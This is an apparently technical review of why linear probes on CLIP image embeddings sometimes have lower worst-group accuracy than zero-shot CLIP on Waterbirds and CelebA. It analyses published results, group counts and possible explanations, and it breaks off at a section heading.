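# Worst-group accuracy of linear probes on CLIP embeddings compared with zero-shot CLIP

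## The two classifiers, the groups and the possible explanations

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. They are trained together so that an image's vector lies close to the vector of text that describes it. Users can classify images with these vectors in two ways. They can write a short text for each class and assign each image to the class whose text vector is nearest, which is called *zero-shot* classification because it needs no labelled images from the dataset. They can also train a small linear classifier, called a *linear probe*, on CLIP's vectors for a set of labelled images.

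The probe is trained on the dataset's own labels and usually has higher average accuracy than zero-shot CLIP, but it can do far worse on some kinds of image. In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022), Zhang and Ré found that a probe for blond hair in celebrity photographs had a worst-group accuracy of 11.9%, compared with 74.0% for zero-shot CLIP. Other experiments have found a smaller drop, no drop, or a gain.

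Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported a version of the puzzle in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP. Fitting a probe to ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs, raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but slightly lowered average accuracy on seven related test sets from other sources. They asked whether the gain came from spurious correlations, meaning patterns that hold in one dataset but not in general, and had no confident answer. They also warned that zero-shot CLIP can use any spurious correlation that its pre-training data share with the test images.

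### Two linear rules on one embedding

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. The image encoder, or *backbone*, is either a ResNet (a convolutional network, such as RN-50) or a Vision Transformer (such as ViT-L/14). The text encoder is a Transformer. A linear projection maps each encoder's output into a shared space, and the resulting vector is the *embedding* of the image or text. For each batch of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs, training computes the cosine similarity of all $N^2$ combinations of image and text, then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lower that of the other $N^2-N$ combinations.

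For zero-shot classification, let $v_c$ be the text embedding of a prompt for class $c$, such as "A photo of a celebrity with blond hair". Write $u$ for the image embedding, and put a hat on a vector scaled to unit length. The probability of class $c$ is then

$$p(c \mid u)=\frac{\exp(\hat v_c^\top \hat u/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\hat v_k^\top \hat u/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ makes the probabilities sharper or flatter but never changes which class comes out on top.

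A linear probe leaves the backbone frozen and learns a weight vector $w_c$, and usually an intercept $b_c$, for each class. Its probabilities are the softmax of the scores $w_c^\top u+b_c$, and training looks for the weights that minimise the average cross-entropy over $n$ labelled images,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log p(y_i \mid u_i),$$

often with an added penalty on large weights. Minimising a plain average over the training set is *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. *Full fine-tuning* goes further and updates the backbone as well.

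With two classes, only the difference between their scores affects the prediction. Zero-shot CLIP predicts class 1 when $(\hat v_1-\hat v_0)^\top u>0$, and the probe does so when $(w_1-w_0)^\top u>b_0-b_1$. Both rules have the form $w^\top u>t$, so the classifiers differ only in the weight vector $w$ and the threshold $t$. Zero-shot CLIP gets its weight vector from text, while the probe learns its own from labelled images. Radford and colleagues similarly describe the zero-shot classifier as a logistic regression with no bias whose weights the text encoder generates.

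The probe can therefore always reproduce the zero-shot rule, because that rule is one of the settings its training searches over. Radford and colleagues took the features for their Vision Transformer probes from just before the projection, but the projection is linear, so the zero-shot rule is available there too. If the probe's worst-group accuracy is lower than zero-shot CLIP's, the reason is that training settled on a different rule, not that linear rules on CLIP's embeddings are too weak to match it.

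Some probes have no intercept (Zhang and Ré write theirs without one), but their threshold can still vary. If the embeddings have a nonzero mean $m$, then $w^\top u=w^\top m+w^\top(u-m)$, and the term $w^\top m$ is the same for every image, so it acts as an intercept. Zero-shot CLIP has an effective threshold for the same reason. The wording of the prompts determines that threshold, regardless of how common each class is in the dataset.

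### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most of the evidence comes from two datasets that *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) set up to study spurious correlations. In each, a *spurious attribute* is correlated with the class label in the training data but does not define the class. A *group* is the set of examples that share one class and one value of the attribute, so two classes and two attribute values make four groups.

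Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, using their annotated outlines, and pasting them onto scenes from the Places dataset. The water backgrounds are oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forests. Seabirds (such as gulls and pelicans) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) are labeled waterbirds, and all other species are labeled landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background, while in the validation and test sets each class splits evenly between the two backgrounds.

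CelebA involved no such editing. It is a collection of celebrity faces with annotated attributes, and Sagawa and colleagues used blond hair as the class and the dataset's male/female label as the spurious attribute, keeping the official splits. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the full counts:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
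| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

Sources differ slightly on the sizes of the two large Waterbirds groups. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) gives 3,486 landbirds on land and 1,069 waterbirds on water. By either count, the training and validation sets together hold 4,615 landbirds and 1,379 waterbirds, so the same photographs seem to have been divided differently between the two sets. Sagawa and colleagues give only the total of 4,795 and the smallest group of 56, but they describe a validation set with evenly divided backgrounds. The table's counts are the ones to use for the original dataset because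 they fit that description, whereas the validation set of Holstege and colleagues has 13 waterbirds on land and 241 on water.

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found in *MaskTune* that some landbirds in Waterbirds were labelled as waterbirds, and that some background scenes already had birds in them. After they corrected both problems, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 80.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported, though the two figures come from separate training runs and the corrections may not explain the whole difference. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water birds. All three names contain the letters "tern", which suggests that a text search for terns caused the mistake.

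With 200 species and 5,794 test images, three species would make up roughly 7% of the test images labeled as waterbirds. The mislabeling slightly favors the probe, because a probe can learn the mistake from the training labels, while zero-shot CLIP is marked wrong whenever it correctly classifies a meadowlark as a landbird.

### What the accuracy figures measure

*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of the four group accuracies. *Average accuracy* depends on how the groups are weighted, and the Waterbirds test set has a different mix of groups from the training set. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set and 11.1% of the test set, so a 50-point fall in that group's accuracy lowers the weighted average by 0.6 points and a plain average over test images by 5.5 points. The choice of average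 matters most for a classifier that uses only the background, which has a weighted average of 95.0%, a plain average of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Holstege and colleagues instead report the unweighted mean of the group accuracies.

CelebA's test set has nearly the same mix as its training set, so the convention hardly matters there. But a classifier can average in the high eighties on CelebA and have learned next to nothing about hair. One that answers "not blond" to every photograph gets 138,503 of the 162,770 training images right. Its average accuracy is 85.1% by training proportions and 86.7% on the unweighted test images, with 0% in both blond groups.

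By the same counts, sex predicts hair color better for men than for women in CelebA. About 2% of the men in the training set are blond, compared with 24% of the women, so someone who knew only a person's sex would do best to guess "not blond" every time. In Waterbirds, 85% of birds on water are waterbirds and 98% of birds on land are landbirds, so the background alone supports a confident guess in either direction.

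Small test groups make it hard to measure a drop in accuracy precisely. For a group of $n$ images and a true accuracy $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 180 blond men, this is 3.7 points at 50% accuracy and 2.2 points at 90%. With 642 waterbirds on land, it is 2.0 and 1.2 points. A five-point difference between two classifiers on blond men is weak evidence, although scoring both on the same 180 photographs makes the comparison somewhat more precise than using two separate samples. A sixty-point difference is too large to be this kind of noise. The formula covers only the test images. It leaves out variation from which 56 waterbirds on land happened to be in the training set and errors in choosing training settings by validation accuracy. With 13 validation images in the smallest group, the standard error of validation accuracy at 50% is 14 points.

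### Four explanations and their predictions

Two kinds of imbalance affect the rarest groups. *Class imbalance* is unequal numbers of examples per class, and *group imbalance* is unequal numbers per group within a class. Among the men in CelebA's training set, the odds against blond hair are 66,874 to 1,387, or 48 to 1. These odds are the product of two factors: non-blond people outnumber blond people by 5.7 to 1, and men are 8.4 times as common among the non-blond as among the blond. In Waterbirds, the odds against a bird on land being a waterbird are 62 to 1, the product of 3.3 for the classes and 18.9 for the background. By Bayes' rule, a classifier that can detect the attribute and minimizes average loss should predict the rarer class only when the evidence from the hair or the bird outweighs the full odds. Balancing the classes removes the factor of 5.7 or 3.3 but leaves the factor of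 8.4 or 18.9.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) argue in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the difficulty a spurious correlation causes depends not only on how often attribute and class occur together, but also on how easily the model can predict each. Their measure, $K$, compares an ordinary model with one trained with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the likelihoods that the two models assign to the worst test group. With a ResNet-50 they got 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, the reverse of the order that 8.4 and 18.9 would suggest. However, equalising groups also equalises classes, so $K$ does not separate the effects of group imbalance and class imbalance. Both datasets passed the validity tests the paper proposed, but the worst-group scores of different training methods on one dataset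 correlated only mildly with their scores on the other, so a finding on Waterbirds may not hold on CelebA.

A toy model that Holstege and colleagues use helps to separate the explanations. The class $y$ and the attribute $a$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ and usually agree. An example has a core coordinate $x_c$ centred on $y$, a spurious coordinate $x_s$ centred on $\gamma a$, where $\gamma$ sets its scale, and many coordinates $\epsilon$ of pure noise. A linear classifier gives it the score

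$$w_c x_c+w_s x_s+w_\epsilon^\top\epsilon+b.$$

Something must go wrong with at least one of these terms for examples in which $a$ and $y$ disagree, the minority examples.

Class imbalance acts mainly through the intercept $b$. When one class is rare, ERM moves the threshold so that the classifier seldom predicts it. If this explains the drop in accuracy, the probe's weight vector may be as good as the zero-shot one or better, and only the threshold is wrong. Both groups of the rare class, blond women as well as blond men, should then lose accuracy, while the common class gains. Either weighting the classes equally in the loss or moving the threshold after training should repair the drop. In CelebA, equal class weighting gives each blond example a weight of 3.35 and each non-blond example 0.59. A fair test would also allow zero-shot CLIP's threshold to be adjusted, since it depends on the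 prompts.

Small-sample overfitting acts through $w_\epsilon$. The classifier gets its few minority training examples right by way of accidental features that do not recur in new images. Minority accuracy should be high in training and low in testing, and more minority examples should close the gap. An experiment by Sagawa and colleagues shows this pattern next to a very different one. They fine-tuned whole ResNet-50 networks, not probes, by ERM, and recorded worst-group accuracy on both training and test data:

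| Training | Waterbirds, train / test | CelebA, train / test |
|---|---|---|
| To convergence, standard penalty on weights | 100.0% / 60.0% | 99.9% / 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 35.7% / 21.3% | 40.4% / 37.8% |
| One pass through the data | 7.1% / 6.7% | 14.2% / 25.0% |

Only the top row looks like overfitting. A probe can memorise much less than a whole network. The RN-50 embedding has 1,024 coordinates, which is easily enough to memorise 56 waterbirds on land, but less obviously enough for 1,387 blond men among 162,770 faces. Overfitting is therefore a more plausible explanation in Waterbirds than in CelebA, unless the experimenter trains the probe on a small subset.

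A greater weight on the spurious attribute means that $w_s$ is larger relative to $w_c$ in the probe than in the classifier built from text prompts. This need not be a fault in training. Where 95% of each class has the matching background and the bird is hard to make out, the background improves the guess, and a probe with unlimited data from the same mix would still use it. Under this explanation, the drop should remain after class balancing and after adding any amount of data in the same proportions. It should also appear in both groups that break the pattern, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, while the two matching groups gain. The evidence has to show that the probe uses the background more than zero-shot CLIP does, because zero-shot CLIP may use it too.

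This explanation can also hold alongside overfitting. In the toy model with equal classes and many noise coordinates, Holstege and colleagues found that the classifier uses the spurious coordinate to classify the majority and fits the minority through noise. It then classifies minority examples correctly in training but misclassifies them in testing, as expected from overfitting, but it fits them through noise because it relies on the spurious attribute.

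The remaining possible explanation is incomplete training, in which the optimiser stops before the weights reach the minimum. Suppose the toy classifier starts from zero weights, with $\gamma=5$ and 90% of examples following the pattern. The first gradient step is proportional to the average of $y$ times each coordinate, which is 1 for the core coordinate and 4 for the spurious one. After this step, a typical minority example gets 1 point towards its true class and 20 against. Later steps begin to correct this because they depend more on the examples that are still misclassified. A probe that stops early should therefore misclassify minority examples in both training and testing, as in the bottom row of the table, and should improve with more steps. Low training accuracy alone does not show that training was incomplete. In the middle row, the penalty kept the networks from fitting the minority,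 and a greater weight on the spurious attribute can leave minority training examples misclassified even at the true minimum.

The question has a definite answer for a linear probe, but not for a deep network. The probe's loss is convex, and with a penalty on the weights, only one weight vector minimizes it. Two experimenters who use the same embeddings, labels, penalty and class weights will therefore get the same weight vector if both train to convergence. Radford and colleagues fitted their probes with L-BFGS, a solver suited to such problems, for up to 1,000 iterations, and Holstege and colleagues required every fit to converge. A probe trained by stochastic gradient descent for a fixed number of passes at a small learning rate may stop before it converges. Training it for longer, or fitting a probe to the same embeddings with a solver that checks for convergence, would show how much of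 a drop is due to stopping early.

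## The 2022 experiment that reported the drop

The CelebA result of 11.9% comes from a larger comparison. Zhang and Ré wanted to know whether models such as CLIP perform well on all groups without further training, and whether extra training that takes little compute helps. They compared zero-shot classification with a linear probe on seven image datasets using RN-50, and published the same comparison for four of them using ViT-L/14. The probe had lower worst-group accuracy than zero-shot classification in three of these eleven comparisons and higher accuracy in the other eight, sometimes by a wide margin.

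### How they trained and selected the classifiers

Zhang and Ré trained the probe by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. They used batches of 128 images and trained for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data), or 50 on CelebA. They tried learning rates of $10^{-3}$, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$ and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They chose a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ and a weight decay of $5\times10^{-5}$ for every dataset. The results are means over three random seeds.

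The experiment used group labels on the validation images to tune both classifiers. For the probe, the researchers kept the settings and the epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. For zero-shot CLIP, they tried several prompt templates and kept the best by the same measure. For Waterbirds, this gave prompts like "This is a picture of a waterbird." The zero-shot results therefore depended on labels, but only through the choice of prompt.

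This rule selects the epoch with the best validation score, so the probe's low scores are unlikely to come from stopping at a bad epoch. But the rule does not show that the probes had converged. The selected learning rate was the largest of the three tried on every dataset, so a larger one might have done better. Incomplete training is more plausible for Waterbirds, where 100 epochs amount to about 3,800 updates, than for CelebA, where 50 epochs amount to about 63,600.

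### Three falls in eleven comparisons

Five of the seven image datasets have no counterpart to the water backgrounds of Waterbirds. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 sort ImageNet photographs into broad categories, and the groups are narrower types within a category, such as gibbons and gorillas among the apes. CIFAR-10.001 and CIFAR-10.02 each combine the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs with a later collection of the same ten classes, and the groups are the two sources within each class. FMoW-WILDS has satellite images of 62 kinds of building or land use, grouped by region of the world. Zhang and Ré report these accuracies, in percent:

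| Backbone and dataset | Worst group, zero-shot | Worst group, probe | Average, zero-shot | Average, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN-50, Waterbirds | 36.6 | 7.9 | 92.2 | 93.5 |
| RN-50, CelebA | 74.0 | 11.9 | 81.9 | 94.7 |
| RN-50, Living-17 | 6.0 | 53.3 | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| RN-50, Nonliving-26 | 6.0 | 32.0 | 72.3 | 82.3 |
| RN-50, CIFAR-10.001 | 31.4 | 44.0 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| RN-50, CIFAR-10.02 | 39.1 | 51.3 | 69.9 | 77.7 |
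| RN-50, FMoW-WILDS | 10.5 | 21.6 | 13.2 | 24.1 |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 25.7 | 65.9 | 87.3 | 97.6 |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 62.1 | 28.3 | 71.9 | 94.7 |
| ViT-L/14, Living-17 | 4.0 | 84.0 | 86.6 | 98.6 |
| ViT-L/14, CIFAR-10.02 | 72.0 | 87.5 | 93.2 | 96.1 |

The probe raised average accuracy every time, but its worst-group accuracy fell on two of seven datasets with RN-50 (Waterbirds and CelebA) and on one of four with ViT-L/14 (CelebA). The experiment also included two text datasets, using embeddings from the language model GPT-Neo, and the probe raised worst-group accuracy on both.

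The worst-group figures do not name the group, but the averages narrow it down. On CelebA, the RN-50 probe got only 5.3% of photographs wrong. Blond women make up about 12% of the test set, so if only 11.9% of them had been right, they alone would have pushed the error rate to 11%. The non-blond groups are larger still, so the worst group has to be blond men. The same arithmetic shows that the probe classified at least 63% of blond women correctly. On Waterbirds, the worst group must be one of the two with mismatched backgrounds, and at least 75% of waterbirds on water were right. (The Waterbirds average has to be weighted by the training proportions. A plain average over the test images could not exceed 89.8% if any group scored 7.9%.)

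A general bias against predicting the rarer class is not enough to explain either result, because the two groups of that class ended up more than 50 points apart. It could still explain part of the CelebA result. Zero-shot RN-50 classified at least 74% of each blond group correctly, so most of its 18.1% error rate came from people who were not blond. It labeled non-blond people as blond in at least 14% of all photographs, which is about as many as there are blond people in the dataset. The probe made far fewer of these errors. It moved the threshold a long way towards "not blond", and accuracy fell most for blond men.

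Some of the gains on other datasets reflect a weak zero-shot classifier more than a strong probe. A broad category name can describe one of the types within it poorly, and zero-shot RN-50 classified only 6.0% of the worst group correctly on both Living-17 and Nonliving-26. When Zhang and Ré added group information to the prompts, zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Nonliving-26 rose to 56.0% and average accuracy to 87.1%, both well above the probe's. Compared with those prompts, the RN-50 probe would have lower worst-group accuracy on a third dataset, Nonliving-26. On Living-17, the prompts raised worst-group accuracy to 30.0%, still below the probe's 53.3%.

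### Rare groups and distant embeddings

According to Zhang and Ré, probes can help a great deal when the training groups are balanced, as in Living-17, but in some cases they lower worst-group accuracy when a minority group is rare. Their results show that rarity alone is not enough to cause a drop. In CIFAR-10.02, the largest group within a class has 4,039 training images and the smallest has 431, a ratio of 9 to 1, yet the probe raised worst-group accuracy by 12.2 points with RN-50 and 15.5 with ViT-L/14. CIFAR-10.001 has a similar ratio, and its worst group gained 12.6 points. The regions in FMoW-WILDS differ in size by 22 to 1, although that ratio is for the whole dataset and not within each class.

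The ratios within classes are larger in the datasets where the probe did harm, at 16 to 1 among blond people in CelebA and 19 to 1 among waterbirds in Waterbirds. A more important difference is probably how well the group predicts the class. In CIFAR-10.02, the newer collection is the minority in every class, but both collections have about equal numbers of each class, so a photograph's source gives almost no hint of whether it shows a frog or a truck. Using the source would therefore do little to reduce a probe's average loss, and what the probe learns about frogs from the larger collection can carry over to the smaller one. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the attribute strongly predicts the class, and the rare groups are the ones for which that prediction is wrong.

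Living-17 may not be balanced either. Zhang and Ré adapted it from a benchmark that trains a classifier on some types of animal and tests it on others. They added 5% of the images of each test type to the training data and measured accuracy on all types. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per type, so 5% is about 64. Yet they list the smallest group as having 1,009 images, which is only possible if the count excludes the added types. If so, the probe made its largest gains on a dataset where some groups were outnumbered by about 20 to 1. These groups, too, have no attribute associated with the wrong class.

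The Waterbirds results show that a spurious correlation and rare groups are not enough to make worst-group accuracy fall. The RN-50 and ViT-L/14 probes had the same photographs, labels and group sizes, but worst-group accuracy fell by 28.7 points with RN-50 and rose by 40.2 with ViT-L/14. The difference must come from the embeddings, or from how far the same SGD settings take a probe on each of them.

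Their other explanation is that accuracy on a group is poor when CLIP gives images of the same class very different embeddings depending on their group. To check this, they measured the cosine similarity and Euclidean distance between the embeddings of such images for several backbones, before and after training an *adapter*, a small two-layer network that transforms the image embedding before it is compared with the text embeddings. Worst-group accuracy was higher when the groups' embeddings were closer together.

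This may help explain why some groups are hard for zero-shot CLIP and for adapters, but it cannot explain why a probe does worse than zero-shot CLIP. Both classifiers use the same frozen embeddings, so the distances between groups are the same. A linear classifier is also unaffected by distance perpendicular to its weight vector. Blond men and blond women can lie far apart in a direction that encodes sex and still fall on the same side of the hair-color boundary. The cause must be the probe's weight vector or its threshold.

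The CelebA embeddings allow a better linear classifier than either the zero-shot classifier or the probe. Zhang and Ré tested WiSE-FT, which takes a weighted average of the two classifiers' weights. With RN-50, it reached 85.6% on the worst group, compared with 74.0% for the zero-shot classifier and 11.9% for the probe. With ViT-L/14, it reached 80.0%, also above both.

Zhang and Ré's method, a *contrastive adapter*, also gives some evidence on the two explanations, because it combines a remedy for each. Its training pulls images of the same class together and oversamples the images that zero-shot CLIP gets wrong. In the published version of the paper, they tested the two parts separately with RN-50. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% with an ordinary adapter, 84.5% with oversampling alone, and 51.4% with pulling images together alone. On Waterbirds, the figures were 60.8%, 56.3%,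 and 75.2%, in the same order. The rarity of the minority group therefore seems to matter more on CelebA than on Waterbirds, at least for adapters.

### Two zero-shot figures for Waterbirds

The size of the RN-50 drop on Waterbirds is uncertain because Zhang and Ré report two sets of results for the zero-shot classifier. Its accuracy is 36.6% on the worst group and 92.2% on average in the main text, but 49.8% and 91.0% in the appendix. The probe's worst-group accuracy is 7.9% in both places, so the drop is either 28.7 or 41.9 points.

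The appendix figures are identical to those for WiSE-FT on the same dataset. One possible explanation is that the WiSE-FT result is the zero-shot result. Zhang and Ré tried eleven mixtures for WiSE-FT, including one that gave the probe no weight, and that one may have done best on the validation set. Elsewhere in the appendix, they write that zero-shot classification did at least as well as any mixture on Waterbirds. This supports the explanation, because it cannot be true if zero-shot scored 36.6% and a mixture scored 49.8%. Another possibility is a copying mistake. It would not be the only one, since the Waterbirds results for two versions of another method are swapped between the appendix and the main text. The preprint's introduction also gives Living-17's 6.0% as a CelebA result, which Zhang and Ré corrected in the published version. The direction of the result is the same in either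 case, since the probe is far below both zero-shot figures.

### Where the probe results reappear

The same probe results appear in *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), but they are probably not a replication. The paper lists worst-group and average accuracies for ordinary probes on Waterbirds, CelebA and Living-17 with both backbones, and all twelve figures match those of Zhang and Ré to the decimal. However, it describes a different training recipe for all its methods, with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ that decays to zero, batches of 512 on CelebA, and classifiers initialized from the zero-shot weights. Zhang and Ré's Waterbirds result varied by about a point between seeds, so a new recipe would be unlikely to reproduce all twelve figures exactly.

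Another row makes copying almost certain. On Living-17, Zhu and colleagues report that a method called JTT (Just Train Twice) scores 44.0% and 86.4% with RN-50, and 78.7% and 97.3% with ViT-L/14. Zhang and Ré reported the same four figures for a different method, a probe retrained on rebalanced data.

Zhu and colleagues list the copied probe results beside new zero-shot results, which changes the apparent effect of the probe. With their own prompts, they report a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 54.2% for RN-50 on Waterbirds, so the drop to the probe's 7.9% grows to 46.3 points. For ViT-L/14 on CelebA, they report 27.0%, which turns the 33.8-point drop into a gain of 1.3 points. On Living-17, their higher zero-shot figures reduce the probe's gain from 47 points to 15 with RN-50, and from 80 to 36 with ViT-L/14.

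The copying also affects how Zhu and colleagues judge their own method. They add its components one at a time to measure each one's contribution, starting from the ordinary probe's 7.9% on Waterbirds. The next version scores 54.4%, but part of that 46.5-point gain could come from the change of recipe rather than the added component.

Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024) repeated the measurement themselves in *FairerCLIP*. Their probe results differ from the earlier ones and have their own error bars, and they timed the training on their own machine. With RN-50, the probe's worst-group accuracy was 13.2% on Waterbirds and 13.1% on CelebA, compared with 39.6% and 75.9% for zero-shot CLIP. With ViT-L/14, the probe scored 20.1 points higher than zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds and 42.4 points lower on CelebA. All four changes are in the same direction as in the original experiment.

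Two other papers report results that look comparable but do not come from linear probes. In *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, You, Min and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP's own final projection layer on the class labels. In their RN-50 experiments, this layer takes a 7-by-7 grid of image features as input, so it receives more information than a probe on the finished embedding. It reached 45.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 52.8% on the worst group of CelebA. *Cross-Modality Debiasing* (Pang, Hoang and Zhou, 2024) reports 44.2% on CelebA for an adapter.

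| Source | RN-50, Waterbirds | RN-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA | Origin of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | 7.9 | 11.9 | 65.9 | 28.3 | Own probes |
| Zhu and colleagues | 7.9 | 11.9 | 65.9 | 28.3 | Almost certainly copied |
| Dehdashtian and colleagues | 13.2 | 13.1 | 65.4 | 30.4 | Own probes |
| You and colleagues | 45.6 | 52.8 | 57.9 | 23.3 | Own runs, projection layer (ViT at higher resolution) |

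For these four combinations of backbone and dataset, the papers therefore contain two independent sets of probe measurements, not three, and for Living-17 they contain only one.

The two sets of results agree closely except on Waterbirds with RN-50, where they differ by 5.3 points, several times the variation between seeds, so some detail of the training or data must have differed. Otherwise the experiments were similar, because Dehdashtian and colleagues followed Zhang and Ré's experimental settings. The agreement between the results makes a simple error in the original runs unlikely. But if the settings caused part of the drop, for example by stopping the Waterbirds probe before it converged, both experiments could show it.

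## Waterbirds: a drop that other probes do not reproduce

Of the two RN-50 drops, the one on Waterbirds is harder to trust. Dehdashtian and colleagues also found it, with a probe at 13.2%, but they followed Zhang and Ré's experimental settings. Probes that other researchers trained on Waterbirds in different ways or with different backbones all had higher worst-group accuracy than the zero-shot classifiers in the same papers. The 7.9% is therefore probably due to something about how that probe was trained on RN-50 embeddings, and not to the dataset alone.

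### Seven probes that gained

*On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tests a method that uses CLIP to direct another network's attention to the bird. One baseline, a logistic regression on CLIP's image features, classified 56.9% of the worst group correctly, compared with 43.5% for zero-shot CLIP.

*Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations* (Dai and Joshi, 2024) argues that CLIP's text embeddings carry unwanted context, such as a desert in the embedding of "a photo of a camel", and that a linear probe on image embeddings is a better starting point. Worst-group accuracy rose by 25 points with a probe trained on a ResNet and by 37 points with one trained on a Vision Transformer.

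Zhu and colleagues report probe results for three more backbones. Their zero-shot figures for these backbones match those of Zhang and Ré to the decimal, so they are probably copies. The probe results are probably new, since the 2022 preprint has none for these backbones.

| Source | Backbone | Worst group, zero-shot | Worst group, probe | Average, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | RN-50 | 36.6 | 7.9 | 93.5 |
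| Dai and Joshi | ResNet, size not given | 36.1 | 61.4 | 96.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues | RN-101 | 33.6 | 62.9 | 96.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 47.0 | 56.8 | 95.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 34.0 | 66.5 | 96.4 |
| Zhang and Ré | ViT-L/14 | 25.7 | 65.9 | 97.6 |
| Dai and Joshi | Vision Transformer, size not given | 35.7 | 72.3 | 97.8 |
| Petryk and colleagues | Not given | 43.5 | 56.9 | 80.6 (all groups equal) |

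Every probe except the RN-50 probe in the top row had higher worst-group accuracy than zero-shot CLIP, by between 10 and 40 points. The largest score in the table is for Dai and Joshi's Vision Transformer, with unrounded accuracies of 35.67% for zero-shot CLIP and 72.27% for the probe. Of the group sizes in the test set, only 642 is consistent with both percentages, so the worst group was almost certainly waterbirds on land. Zero-shot CLIP recognized 229 of them and the probe recognized 464.

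These probes still do much worse on the worst group than on average. Excluding the logistic regression, whose average counts all groups equally, the seven gaps range from 26 to 86 points. The six probes that gained have gaps of 26 to 39 points. Most of the gap comes from the background. When Dai and Joshi erased the backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 87.2% with the ResNet probe and 91.1% with the other.

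### How the training differed

The four papers describe their probes in very different detail:

| Source | Optimizer | Penalty on weights | Starting weights | When training ended | Zero-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | SGD, momentum 0.9, learning rate $10^{-3}$ | $5\times10^{-5}$ | Not given | Best of up to 100 epochs, by worst-group validation accuracy | "This is a picture of a waterbird." |
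| Zhu and colleagues | SGD, momentum 0.9, learning rate $2\times10^{-4}$ falling to zero | $5\times10^{-5}$ | Zero-shot weights | Best of 100 epochs, by the same measure | Probably as above, since the figures match |
| Dai and Joshi | Not given | Not given | Not given | After one epoch | "a photo of a waterbird" |
| Petryk and colleagues | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

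Petryk and colleagues say their logistic regression follows the CLIP paper. If they copied its full procedure, they used L-BFGS, which should come close to the minimum on a dataset this small.

Dai and Joshi's ResNet probe may allow the most useful comparison, which is between two probes on the same RN-50 embeddings. Their zero-shot ResNet scored 36.1% on the worst group and 92.9% on average. Zhang and Ré report 36.6% and 92.2% for RN-50, and 33.6% and 90.0% for RN-101. The prompts differ, so the closer match to RN-50 only suggests that Dai and Joshi used that backbone. If so, two linear classifiers on the same embeddings and labels ended up 53 points apart, and only the training can account for the gap.

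### Signs that the RN-50 probe stopped early

The RN-50 probe's average accuracy was 93.5%, below the 95.0% of a rule that uses only the background. This is lower than expected, because a probe trained by ERM should do well on average, even though it may do poorly on the worst group.

The RN-50 embeddings allow better results on both measures. Zhang and Ré also tried a nearest-neighbor lookup, which fits no weights and gives each test image the class of the most similar training image. It scored 39.9% on the worst group and 93.9% on average. Their ordinary adapter, trained on the same embeddings, scored 60.8% and 96.0%.

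Overfitting could also lower both figures, but the selection rule makes this explanation less likely. An RN-50 embedding does allow more overfitting than a ViT-L/14 embedding, because it has 1,024 coordinates instead of 768. But if the probe had done well early and then started to memorize the training images, the rule would have kept an early epoch. The final score of 7.9% suggests that no epoch was much better, at least on the 133 validation images of waterbirds on land.

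The same reasoning suggests that the probe did not start from the text weights. If it had, its initial accuracy would have been roughly the zero-shot accuracy, and the rule would have kept one of the first epochs, unless the 38 updates in the first epoch were enough to lose that accuracy.

Incomplete training fits these facts better. A probe that starts near zero first learns the most common patterns in the training set, where most birds are landbirds and most waterbirds are on water. Partway through training, it would classify nearly every bird on land as a landbird and still miss some of the waterbirds on water, which would put its average accuracy below 95%. Slow training would also explain why the largest of the three learning rates worked best. None of these papers tests this hypothesis.

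### How the length of the embeddings could slow training

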